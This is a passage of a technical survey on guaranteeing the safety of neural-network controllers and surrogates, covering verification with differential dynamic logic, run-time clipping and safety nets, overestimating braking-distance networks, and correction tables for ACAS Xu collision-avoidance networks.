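A clipping layer can enforce the envelope while the car drives. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead presents a way to check in advance that the network never leaves the envelope. Analysing a network by itself can't show that the machine it controls stays safe over time, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, also points out. But the envelope's proof already covers the car's motion, so it is enough to check that the network returns an action inside the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant.

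Even with only two or three inputs, checking a fine grid of states leaves the states between the grid points unchecked. Teuber and colleagues instead use the structure of ReLU networks, which divide their input space into regions where the output is a linear function of the inputs. Existing tools can search these regions for violations of linear limits, but a braking distance involves the square of the speed. Their tool, N3V, therefore encloses the curved limits between straight lines, uses an existing tool to search for violations, and checks each candidate against the exact formula. In one run on a cruise-control network, this check rejected 1,889 regions as false alarms.

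Their cruise-control model is simpler than the one above because the leader drives at constant speed. They trained two networks, with 128 and 256 ReLU units, to follow it. According to N3V, about 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes in the model. In one crash, the car passed through a state with a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Braking at the model's maximum of 100 from that state would shrink the gap by only 3.1 before the car matched the leader's speed, so a safe action was available but the network output a different one.

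Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, N3V certified it as safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 combined with a small range of relative speeds. The researchers suggest an emergency-braking backup for those cases. Checking the retrained network took about two minutes. The result demonstrates the method but is little evidence about actual cars, because if the units are metres and seconds, a braking strength of 100 is more than ten times what a good car can achieve.

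The aircraft study used networks, built by other researchers, that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. There is one network for each of eight previous instructions. For an intruder in level flight, N3V proved two of the networks safe, those for the previous instructions "do not climb" and "do not descend". It found the other six unsafe, each with between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses this to a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft come dangerously close. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found failures even in the two networks proved safe for level flight. Teuber and colleagues also left out the message that there is no conflict, so their proof doesn't cover cases where a network gives that message wrongly.

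A third study, of a controller that steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, shows that ordinary testing can miss unsafe behavior. The network flew the airship for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but N3V found that the network could act unsafely in large parts of its input space. Crashes required particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator almost never produced because it drew the wind at random.

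### Rounding errors and imperfect brakes

These proofs ignore rounding, as does the model proof that VeriPhy starts from. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) studied the effect of small errors in arithmetic, sensors and actuators. They found that the cruise-control envelope from the 2024 study no longer guaranteed safety with even small errors in the output. The envelope allowed states in which only full braking avoids a crash, so if the brakes deliver slightly less than full force, the car can't avoid one.

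A robot that can only stand still or drive towards a wall illustrates the problem. At a distance p from the wall, any speed up to p/T is safe for the next T seconds. But when the robot is touching the wall, even a tiny error in a commanded speed of zero pushes it into the wall. Braking earlier doesn't help, because the errors can add up until the robot reaches the wall anyway. If the robot can also reverse, an engineer can solve the problem by lowering the upper bound from p/T to p/T − δ, where δ is the largest possible error in the speed. Close to the wall, this bound is negative, so the robot backs away.

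The car in the earlier example needs a similar reserve. Suppose its actual acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s². A command of −6 then guarantees only 5.5 m/s² of braking, so the layer must calculate the upper bound with b = 5.5 and then subtract a further 0.5. At a gap of 30 metres, this lowers the upper bound from 2.92 to 0.71 m/s². An error of 0.01, which might come from rounding, lowers it only to 2.88. A reserve for rounding therefore narrows the permitted range very little, but without any reserve even the smallest error invalidates the proof.

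Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the cruise-control envelope and proved it safe for output errors of up to 1.0, or 1% of the model's maximum braking. Checking the network against the stricter requirement took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. A second tool then generated code that uses 31- and 32-bit arithmetic and keeps rounding error below that limit. Any error in the brakes also counts toward the limit, so engineers have to divide it between rounding and the brakes.

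Rounding errors are harder to handle when a network chooses among a few fixed actions, such as full braking, constant speed and full acceleration, because a tiny error near the boundary between two actions can change which one it chooses. In a version of the cruise-control study with these three actions, the researchers therefore had to show that wherever an error of 0.01 could change the network's choice, the new choice was also safe.

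### A safety net for a vehicle that follows waypoints

*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, describes enforcing a safety envelope while an off-road vehicle steers through a series of points, each with a required heading and a speed limit. "Safe" here means that the vehicle can still reach the next point within a given error. If it gets too close to the point while off to one side, its minimum turning radius may prevent it from doing so.

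The usual description by position and velocity led to formulas too large to handle, so Kopylov and colleagues described the vehicle by two points, the centres of the tightest left and right turns it could make at that moment. A state is safe if the vehicle isn't facing backwards and neither centre lies in a forbidden zone near the target. They proved that a safe action always leads to another safe state, and that every safe state short of the target has at least one safe action. The second theorem corresponds to the proof that L never exceeds U. The work took several person-months.

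KeYmaera X includes the ModelPlex method, which turns such a proof into a short list of inequalities that software can check with negligible computation. If the network's action satisfies the inequalities, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the safety net replaces it with a safe action. An early version of the envelope was so narrow that too many of the route planner's waypoints were classified as unreachable, and the team had to relax the definition, redo the proof and retrain the networks.

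In a simple simulation, an early network reached more than 99% of the reachable waypoints, and the safety net also worked. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately to its controls, so the team trained a new network in a more realistic simulator. The people who evaluated this network reported that it followed the path more closely than the old controller but sometimes accelerated too aggressively. The team could not adapt the safety net as easily, because its proof assumes that steering takes effect instantly, and redoing the proof is much harder than retraining a network. Kopylov and colleagues state that the safety net is "not yet applicable to the real vehicle".

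### Enforcing the envelope or proving that the network respects it

If a network is proved to stay inside the envelope, clipping would not change its output in any state the proof covers (clip(y) = y), so the guarantee doesn't reduce accuracy. The machine also needs no extra software while it runs. Such a proof is useful when a bad action has no obvious replacement, as with the aircraft networks, whose instructions have no nearest safe value to clip to.

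A proof that the network itself is safe has to be repeated after every retraining, and the method works only for small networks. The largest network in the 2024 study had 270 ReLU units. Clipping doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size and stays valid after retraining. It can also be used with a network that is safe only 97% of the time and would therefore fail verification.

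Other run-time methods make better use of the network's output than a fixed backup action does. Prebet and colleagues describe a method for networks that assign a probability to each of several actions, in which the software picks the most probable action that the envelope allows. In *Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems*, Mitchell, Yeh and colleagues (2016) clipped the commands of a human pilot flying a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They calculated the safe commands in advance as ellipses, and moved any command outside an ellipse towards the ellipse's centre until it reached the edge. In a 20-second flight, their filter restricted the pilot for about six seconds, when the aircraft was close to leaving its permitted area, and later let a much larger command through unchanged. The calculation ignored delays and sensor errors, and the researchers doubted whether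 clipping was the best way to share control with a person.

The layer calculates U from the measured gap at run time, so a sensor error makes U wrong. To stay safe despite such errors, the layer must always assume the shortest gap they allow, which limits acceleration. A verifier can instead check the network's response to every possible error against the true gap in advance. The network may pass this check while giving up less acceleration than the layer does, but only if the accelerations it chooses already leave enough room.

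Both methods depend on the model of motion, and a mismatch between that model and the training simulator can also impair the network's training. Prebet and colleagues applied their method to a highway-driving benchmark and found that its simulator didn't match its written specification. The two networks trained in that simulator had therefore learned under different rules from those in the proof, and the verifier detected many unsafe actions by both.

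The two approaches can be combined, as in the cruise-control study. Verification covers almost the whole range of states, and a small run-time guard handles the rest. Verification also shows where the network would rely on the guard, which designers could otherwise learn only from situations that happened to come up in testing.

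## A braking-distance estimate that must never be too low

The acceleration bounds for the following car use a short formula for its stopping distance. For an airliner on a runway, engineers instead use large simulation programs, which can take too much memory and computing time to run on board (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*). Airbus researchers have therefore studied small neural networks, called surrogates, that imitate such a program.

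A braking-distance estimate is dangerous only when it is too low. If the surrogate returns 1,900 metres for a landing that takes 1,800, the crew may divert to another airport unnecessarily. If it returns 1,700 and the runway is 1,750 metres long, the aircraft runs off the end.

The target function f is the reference program's braking distance, and every output at or above f(x) is safe. The permitted range therefore needs only a lower bound. The ideal lower bound is f(x), but the aircraft can't compute it in flight, so engineers need a substitute that is never below f(x) and as close to it as possible.

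### An enclosure from sampled values

Here, a function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. Braking distance normally increases with speed, so the distance at any speed lies between the distances at a lower and a higher speed.

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² has a braking distance of v²/(2·8) from speed v, which is 56.25 metres from 30 m/s and 60.06 metres from 31 m/s. An engineer who knows only these two values can set L = 56.25 and U = 60.06 for all speeds in between, a width of about 3.8 metres. With ten times as many samples, one every 0.1 m/s, the enclosure just above 30 m/s runs from 56.25 to 56.63 metres, which is about a tenth as wide.

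Any model's output can be clipped to this enclosure. At 30.4 m/s, the true distance is 57.76 metres. If a network returns 62, clipping to the wider enclosure gives 60.06 and reduces the error from 4.2 metres to 2.3. If it returns 55, clipping gives 56.25 and reduces the error from 2.8 metres to 1.5, but the estimate is still too low.

The enclosure's upper bound, U(x), is the only value in it that is certain not to be too low, so the permitted range has to start at U(x).

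### Training a network to stay above the function

A table of upper bounds is already a safe estimate, but it may be too large for an aircraft's computer. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, replace the table with a network that provably lies above f everywhere. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the range of inputs into boxes. For each box, take the lowest corner, where every input is smallest, and pair it with the value of f at the highest corner. For the car, this pairs 30 m/s with 60.06 metres, the distance from 31 m/s.
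2. Train a monotone network to return at least the paired value at each lowest corner.
3. Check every corner. If the network falls short at any of them, enlarge it or train it again.

Suppose the network passes the check, and call its output g. At 30.4 m/s,

g(30.4) ≥ g(30) ≥ f(31) ≥ f(30.4).

The first step holds because the network is monotone, the second because of the check, and the third because f is monotone. The same argument works in every box, so a finite number of checks covers all inputs. The argument also works with several inputs if f is monotone in each. If f decreases as an input increases, as braking distance does with tyre grip, the engineer can reverse that input's sign.

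To make the network monotone, Gauffriau and colleagues allow only non-negative weights and use an activation function that never decreases. After each training step, they set any negative weight to zero. Their loss function penalizes a shortfall more heavily than an excess, and its target lies slightly above the required value. They prove that a large enough network with suitable settings will pass the check if training finds the best weights. Training may not find them, so the check in step 3 is necessary.

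The boxes can differ in size. An adaptive version starts with one box and keeps splitting boxes in half along every input, stopping when f rises by less than a chosen tolerance across a box or the box is very small. In a test with two inputs, a regular grid had 22,500 points, and the adaptive version had 14,898 or 3,315, depending on the tolerance. If the engineer has only a fixed set of examples, the method replaces f at a corner with the smallest recorded output among examples whose inputs are all at least as large as the corner's. This value is never too low, but it may be much too high where examples are sparse.

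### What the guarantee cost in the experiments

Gauffriau and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial function of one input with two large jumps, using 200 samples. The root-mean-square error was 0.10 for the table of upper bounds and 0.23 for the monotone network. Both over-estimated the function on all 100,000 test inputs. An ordinary network trained on values raised by 0.5 was less accurate than both, with an error of 0.59, and still under-estimated the function on 0.5% of the inputs.

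The second experiment used a simulation of a physical process in an aircraft, with six inputs. In flight, the aircraft takes some action if the output is below a threshold. An over-estimate makes the aircraft act less often than it could, but never makes it act when that would be unsafe.

| Network | Root-mean-square error | Test inputs over-estimated | Guaranteed for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
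| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, trained on a grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotone, trained on scattered examples | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The guarantee made the error about 94 times as large as an ordinary network's. Most of the extra error comes from the coarse grid, whose 150,000 points give only about seven values per input. On this grid, f rose by an average of 263 from the lowest corner of a box to the highest, so the monotone network must overestimate f by at least that much at a typical lowest corner, however well it is trained.

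A smooth network is also less accurate than the table. For the car, it must return at least 60.06 metres at 30 m/s and at least 64 metres at 31 m/s, because 64 metres is the braking distance from 32 m/s. Because the network is smooth, its output just below 31 m/s is already close to 64 metres, while the table still gives 60.06. But the network in the aircraft study stores only about 17,000 numbers, roughly a ninth of the number of grid points, and Gauffriau and colleagues considered its accuracy acceptable for the application.

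Later work loosens the restriction on the network. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a design that takes the minimum of several monotone branches, and proves a universal approximation theorem for it. Ducoffe describes a way to certify a network that need not be monotone. In each box, a verifier computes a lower bound on the network's output and compares it with f at the highest corner. If the lower bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box and analyses the network again, without rerunning the reference program. The reference function must still be monotone, and the network's output must still be at least as high as the same upper bounds.

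### How the number of samples grows

The car's braking distance rises from 0 to 100 metres as its speed rises from 0 to 40 m/s. An enclosure at most 1 metre wide everywhere needs at least 100 intervals, because the distance can rise by only 1 metre in each. Equal intervals have to be 0.2 m/s wide, because the distance rises fastest at high speed, so 200 are needed. If the engineer places the endpoints at the speeds where the distance is 0, 1, 2 metres and so on, 100 intervals are enough.

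That choice requires knowing f in advance, but an algorithm can come close to it as it samples. In *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions*, Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and de Montbrun (2023) study an algorithm that always samples in the middle of the box with the largest area. They prove that, for any monotone function of one input, it needs at most a logarithmic factor more samples than the minimum. The total area of the boxes limits the average error, so the algorithm can stop once that area is small enough.

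With more inputs, the grid grows much faster as the enclosure narrows. Suppose f rises steadily by a total of 100 metres, with each input contributing equally. An enclosure 10 metres wide then needs a grid with 11 values per input, and one 1 metre wide needs 101.

| Number of inputs | Samples for a width of 10 m | Samples for a width of 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 121 | 10,201 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 1,030,301 |
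| 6 | 1,771,561 | about 1.06 trillion |

Narrowing the enclosure tenfold takes about nine times as many samples with one input, but about 600,000 times as many with six. Adaptive boxes help if f is flat in large regions or hardly depends on some inputs, but they can't prevent this growth for monotone functions in general.

Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010) prove this in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*. Let each of d inputs range from 0 to 1, and let f be 0 where the inputs add up to less than d/2 and 1 elsewhere. A sample with the value 0 shows only that f is also 0 where no input is larger than the sample's, and this region fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the input space. A sample with the value 1 shows only that f is also 1 where no input is smaller, and the same limit applies to that region. So n samples determine f on at most n/2ᵈ of the space,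 and the enclosure still runs from 0 to 1 everywhere else. With 20 inputs, a thousand samples determine f on less than 0.1% of the space, wherever the engineer places them.

### Shifting an ordinary network upwards

Another way to avoid low estimates is to train an ordinary network and add a fixed margin to its output. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) run the network and the reference program on a fresh set of random inputs, called the calibration set, and use the largest under-estimate as the margin.

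The shifted network's estimate is never too low on the calibration set, but it may be too low on other inputs. For inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, the guarantee limits the probability of this to a small number ε. The researchers choose the margin after looking at the calibration set, so they use a statistical bound that holds for all possible margins at once.

Ducoffe reports results for aircraft braking distance, using 544,000 samples for training and 181,000 for calibration. Before the shift, an ordinary network had a mean squared error of 5.3 and was too low on 55% of test inputs. After the shift, the probability of a low estimate was guaranteed to be at most 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion risk that the calibration set was unrepresentative. The mean squared error rose to 94 for a network trained with the later shift in mind, and to 112 and 142 for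 networks trained without regard to it. The rise to 94 makes the typical error about four times as large. The six-input study used different data, so its 94-fold increase is not directly comparable. The shift has a clear advantage with many inputs, because the number of calibration samples depends on the probability the engineer wants to guarantee, not on the number of inputs.

An engineer who can accept more low estimates can choose a smaller margin. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a general rule for choosing the margin by ranking the errors. With 999 calibration errors and an accepted failure rate of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest under-estimate instead of the largest. The margin can also vary between inputs. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) scales it by the model's uncertainty estimate, so predictions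 with lower estimated uncertainty get a smaller margin.

The shift gives up the guarantee for each individual input. If inputs from the calibration distribution represent actual landings, the estimate may be too low for 4 landings in 10,000, or one in 2,500. These low estimates may be concentrated in one kind of situation, so the estimate could be too low for every landing on a short, icy runway if such landings make up less than one in 2,500 of the total. Ducoffe warns that certification authorities require the tested range of inputs to be wider than the range in actual use. If the calibration inputs cover this wider range evenly and actual flights use only 1% of it, the same guarantee allows up to 4% of actual estimates to be too low.

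If there is room to store an enclosure, shifting the output up by a margin and then clipping it works well. Suppose the network returns 57.2 metres at 30.4 m/s and the margin is 1.5. The shifted output of 58.7 is safe and closer to the true distance of 57.76 than the upper bound of 60.06 is. If the network returns 40 instead, the shifted output is 41.5, and clipping raises it to 56.25, so the estimate is 1.5 metres too low instead of 16.3. Clipping never makes a safe output unsafe, because it never lowers an output below U(x), which is safe.

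### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a software fault weakens the car's brakes whenever braking starts between 30.4 and 30.6 m/s, so that the car needs 66 metres to stop. The distances at 30 and 31 m/s are still 56.25 and 60.06 metres, so the samples remain consistent with a monotone f. But at 30.5 m/s, the upper bound is 5.9 metres too low. If a network has learned the correct 66 metres, clipping its output to the enclosure lowers a safe estimate to an unsafe 60.06 metres.

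The shifted network would probably handle this fault. If the calibration speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 40 m/s, about 900 of the 181,000 samples fall in the faulty band, and any large under-estimates there would increase the margin.

Even a written formula can fail to be monotone without anyone noticing. Gauffriau and colleagues define their artificial function with a printed formula that includes the term −sign(x)·x² + sin(x) for inputs between −1 and 1. This term falls from 0.23 at x = 0.45 to −0.16 at x = 1. With this formula, upper bounds from a fine grid would be too low on about 5% of the domain, but they found no such failure in their test. The first minus sign is probably a misprint, since the function is monotone without it.

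For a real simulation program, samples can disprove monotonicity but not prove it, so the engineer needs an argument from physics or from the program's code. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024), a review, calls such geometric properties "difficult to check by nature". A network is easier to check. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot et al., 2022) computes how much of the input space could contain violations of monotonicity and applies the method to a braking-distance network. This analysis can support the first step of the proof, g(30.4) ≥ g(30), but not the third, f(31) ≥ f(30.4).

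The shifted network's guarantee depends instead on the distribution of inputs. Suppose the network's estimate is too low only above 39 m/s, and only one calibration input in 10,000 is that fast. The guarantee of 4 in 10,000 then holds. But if the car moves to a test track where a fifth of braking starts above 39 m/s, a fifth of the estimates may be too low. The upper bounds from the monotone function remain valid on the track because they hold at every speed in the sampled range, regardless of how often the car reaches that speed.

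Both methods compare the surrogate only with the reference function. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but the reference function still gives 56.25 metres. The engineer can prevent this error by making the road's grip an input. The function then has two inputs, and an enclosure 1 metre wide needs 10,201 samples instead of 101 under the assumptions of the table above.

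## Collision-avoidance networks backed by a table of corrections

Collision-avoidance logic for aircraft, like the reference program for braking distance, needs too much memory to run on board, although it is fast enough. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft, called intruders, and issue an advisory about once a second. ACAS Xa tells pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, has five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

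Engineers calculate a score for every advisory in millions of situations, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. The raw scores fill hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even after engineers thinned out the ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB.

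Small neural networks can imitate the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a set of 45 networks that takes up only about 3 MB. But some of their advisories are wrong, more often when the table calls for a turn, which is where errors matter most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of these networks with the table in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks matched 92–99% of the entries for "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of those that call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from a difference in table versions, because the networks learned from an early one.

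An average over all entries can hide this weakness. One of the five networks matched 98.5% of the "clear of conflict" entries and 59.6% of the others. If 95% of all entries were "clear of conflict", it would match 96.6% overall. Simulated flights can't rule out such errors either. *Reluplex* (2017) points out that even the 1.5 million encounters simulated in earlier certification work leave gaps between the tested inputs of a continuous network.

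### A permitted range with only one value

A wrong advisory has no nearest safe value to clip to, so a layer needs a list of permitted advisories instead of two bounds. The strictest layer permits only the table's advisory, as if L(x) and U(x) were equal, so its output always matches the table. But such a layer would need the whole table on board, which would make the network unnecessary.

A safety net saves memory by storing the correct advisory only where the network is wrong. Engineers build and use it in four steps:

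1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store the correct advisory for each entry where the two differ.
4. In flight, look in the store first. If the situation is there, return the stored advisory, and otherwise run the network.

Engineers train and test the network on the same entries, instead of testing it on unseen examples as usual, because the aim is to memorize a finite table. The table of corrections resembles the run-time guard that Teuber and colleagues suggested for the few states their proofs in differential dynamic logic did not cover. The corrections work with any trained network, including one with built-in output constraints.

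The safety net makes the output match the table, so the output is only as safe as the table. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that researchers had expected ACAS Xu to satisfy, such as a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. The system has five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, and four of the properties failed in at least one of them.

### The first safety net for ACAS Xu

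Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the method, which compares the network and the table over whole regions instead of single entries, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). The values in the table divide the space of situations into boxes, with a table entry at each corner. For each box, a verification tool works out which advisories the network could return anywhere inside. The box passes if each of those advisories is the table's entry for at least one of the box's corners. If the tool can't confirm this, the box goes into the store.

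The researchers first used DeepPoly, a fast tool that never passes a bad box but leaves some good ones undecided. They gave the undecided boxes to two slower tools. To keep the work manageable, they considered only the 304,000 boxes for encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation and flew at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. The full table has 12 values for each aircraft's speed, which form 11 intervals, so covering all speeds would take 11 × 11 = 121 times as many boxes, or about 37 million.

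Christensen and colleagues summarize the results for the two best designs:

| Network design | Agreement with the table | Network size | Store size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes in every layer | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Layers that get narrower | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

The more accurate network needed a store 123 kB smaller but was itself 96 MB larger, so the less accurate network gave the smaller system. The absolute sizes are uncertain, because Boniol and colleagues cite the same study for a total of about 65 MB and attribute most of it to the store.

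### How a less accurate network enlarges the store

Christensen and colleagues studied the trade-off more systematically, using two simplified open-source systems from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). HCAS, which handles turns, has 40 networks that each cover 53,792 table entries. VCAS, which handles climbs and descents, has nine networks that each cover about 4.05 million.

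The researchers compared 120 designs and trained each one five times. They varied four features:

- the activation function: ReLU, LeakyReLU (which lets a small fraction of each negative value through) or GELU (a smooth alternative);
- the number of hidden layers: 2, 3, 5 or 7;
- the number of nodes per layer: 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200;
- the training target: the scores of all advisories, or only which advisory is best.

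ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers and 50 to 100 nodes per layer gave the best balance. Wider networks did not reduce the typical number of errors, and their results varied more between training runs. In the VCAS comparison, small networks trained to predict only the best advisory typically needed a store at most a tenth as large as those trained to predict all the scores. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had trained only one network, a wide one, to predict the best advisory alone.

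For the final systems, Christensen and colleagues kept the best of the five training runs for each network. They used three hidden layers for HCAS and five for VCAS, with 100 nodes per layer.

| System | Table entries | Agreement | Networks | Store | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

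On a desktop processor, both systems return an advisory in less than 50 microseconds on average, far below the one second available. With the store, both match the table at every entry.

The size of the store is proportional to the number of errors. The VCAS networks are wrong on about 814,000 entries, and each correction takes about 285 bytes, so every percentage point of disagreement adds about 99 MiB. The next table gives the store's size at other levels of agreement.

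| Agreement with the table | HCAS store | VCAS store |
|---|---|---|
| 99.65% | 1.5 MiB | 35 MiB |
| 97.77% | 9.8 MiB | 221 MiB |
| 95% | 22 MiB | 496 MiB |
| 90% | 44 MiB | 993 MiB |

With its store of corrections, a network that agrees 90% of the time is as correct as one that agrees 99.65%. But at 90% agreement, the VCAS store would be nearly 1 GiB, too large for the flight computer. A larger VCAS network would be worthwhile if it made fewer errors, because each percentage point of added agreement saves almost 70 times the memory that all nine networks use. For HCAS, even a perfect network would save only 1.54 MiB.

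Christensen and colleagues expect further savings, especially for VCAS, from choosing a separate design for each network. Their results support this. In the comparison of designs, the typical VCAS network needed stored corrections for a much smaller share of entries than the typical HCAS network, yet the final VCAS average is worse, probably because a few of the nine networks account for most of the errors.

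### Whether the safety net saves memory

The HCAS safety net is roughly eight times smaller than the HCAS score table, and the VCAS safety net is roughly five times smaller than the VCAS table. Julian and Kochenderfer give the sizes of these tables as 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB. Compared with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, the safety nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller, but these ratios are larger because HCAS and VCAS are themselves much smaller than ACAS X.

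Even these figures are too favourable to the safety nets, because the tables contain the score of every advisory and the safety nets give only the best one. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte per entry in a fixed order, would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than half the size of the HCAS safety net and less than a sixth of the size of the VCAS one. The HCAS networks alone, at 3.22 MiB, are larger than the plain list. The VCAS safety net is so large mainly because its store keeps the coordinates of every entry and a structure for searching them. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB.

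Boniol and colleagues compress the table without using a network or introducing any errors. They use a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one bit of the input at a time. Neighbouring situations often have the same advisory, so many branches are identical and the software needs to store each only once. This shrinks each of the five ACAS Xu tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Like a network that has learned only the best advisory, the diagrams contain no scores, so they can't combine advice about several intruders.

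It is unclear how these methods compare at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of ACAS Xu conditions would have about 1.2 billion entries per network. They present their safety nets to demonstrate the method, not to estimate the size of a certified system.

### Inputs between the grid points

A network can match the table at every entry and still be wrong between entries. Suppose the table lists a weak left turn for an intruder at 15,000 feet and at 17,000 feet, and the network matches it at both distances. The network might still return "clear of conflict" at 16,000 feet, and testing it only at the table's entries would not reveal the error.

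Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding the measured situation to the nearest one in the table before the software looks in the store or runs the network. The network therefore never receives an input of 16,000 feet, and engineers know its advisory for every input it can receive.

Rounding to the nearest table entry gives the advisory for a slightly different situation. HCAS has an entry for every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 15,000 feet, that moves the intruder about 1,180 feet sideways. Christensen and colleagues note that the original table-based systems interpolate the scores between entries, so a safety net that rounds may give different advice for inputs between entries. Boniol and colleagues, however, describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest entry. If that is correct, a safety net that rounds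 in the same way would match it for every input.

The region-wise check by Damour and colleagues directly covers the distances between table entries. If all corners of a box have the advisory "weak left", the network must return "weak left" everywhere in the box, including at 16,000 feet. In about 13% of their boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the network may return any of these anywhere in the box, even at a corner where the table has another one. The check is therefore stricter than comparing individual entries when the corners agree, but can be more lenient when they differ.

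### Tracing every encounter the network could cause

Julian and Kochenderfer leave the network's errors in place and check whether its advisories can lead to a near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The VCAS networks they used give the same advisory as the table only 94.9% of the time, but a different advisory is not necessarily dangerous.

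The method divides the input space into small cells and uses a verification tool, ReluVal, to find every advisory that the network could return in each cell. ReluVal may include advisories that the network never returns there, but it never misses one that the network does return. The method then assumes that the network could issue any of these advisories anywhere in the cell. From the range of accelerations a pilot might choose in response, it calculates where the aircraft could be one second later and marks as reachable every cell that overlaps this region. It repeats the calculation from all reachable cells. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near midair collision, the network is safe for unlimited time under the assumed motion.

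Suppose an intruder in level flight is 400 to 410 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network can only advise a descent, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², the gap after one second is between 404 and 416 feet. A coarser cell might also include situations in which the network advises a climb. The method must then allow for an upward acceleration of 12.2 ft/s², and the gap could be as small as 392 feet. After another second of either advisory, the smallest possible gap is 372 feet, compared with 420 feet if only a descent is possible. The climb advisory may be impossible in the actual situation, but the method can't rule it out without smaller cells.

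For VCAS with an intruder in level flight, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, most of them at altitudes close to the intruder's. Finding the possible advisories took about 5.5 hours of processor time. As the table shows, the guaranteed vertical gap when the aircraft lose horizontal separation shrinks if the pilot's acceleration may deviate further from the expected value.

| Allowed deviation in acceleration | Smallest vertical gap | Proved safe |
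|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

The last row doesn't prove that the network is unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so the near midair collision may not actually be possible.

HCAS was harder to verify. Proving a separation of 1,046 feet took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and the proof failed when the aircraft's turn rates could deviate even slightly from the expected values. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to issue alerts earlier. The new networks were safe for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they issued alerts more often. The proof also holds only if the intruder is slower than the aircraft it approaches, because an equally fast intruder could chase the aircraft into a near midair collision.

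Sensor errors have the same effect as coarser cells. To allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the researchers enlarged each cell. Many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn. The proof failed because the method could no longer rule out that the network would keep reversing its advice until the aircraft came too close. A rule against repeated reversals might solve this. In VCAS, such a rule prevented the near midair collisions that became possible when pilots took three seconds to respond.

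### From possible advisories to a probability of collision

This method classifies a network as unsafe even if only a very unlikely sequence of accelerations would lead to a near midair collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore assigns a probability to each acceleration and calculates an upper bound on the probability of a near midair collision.

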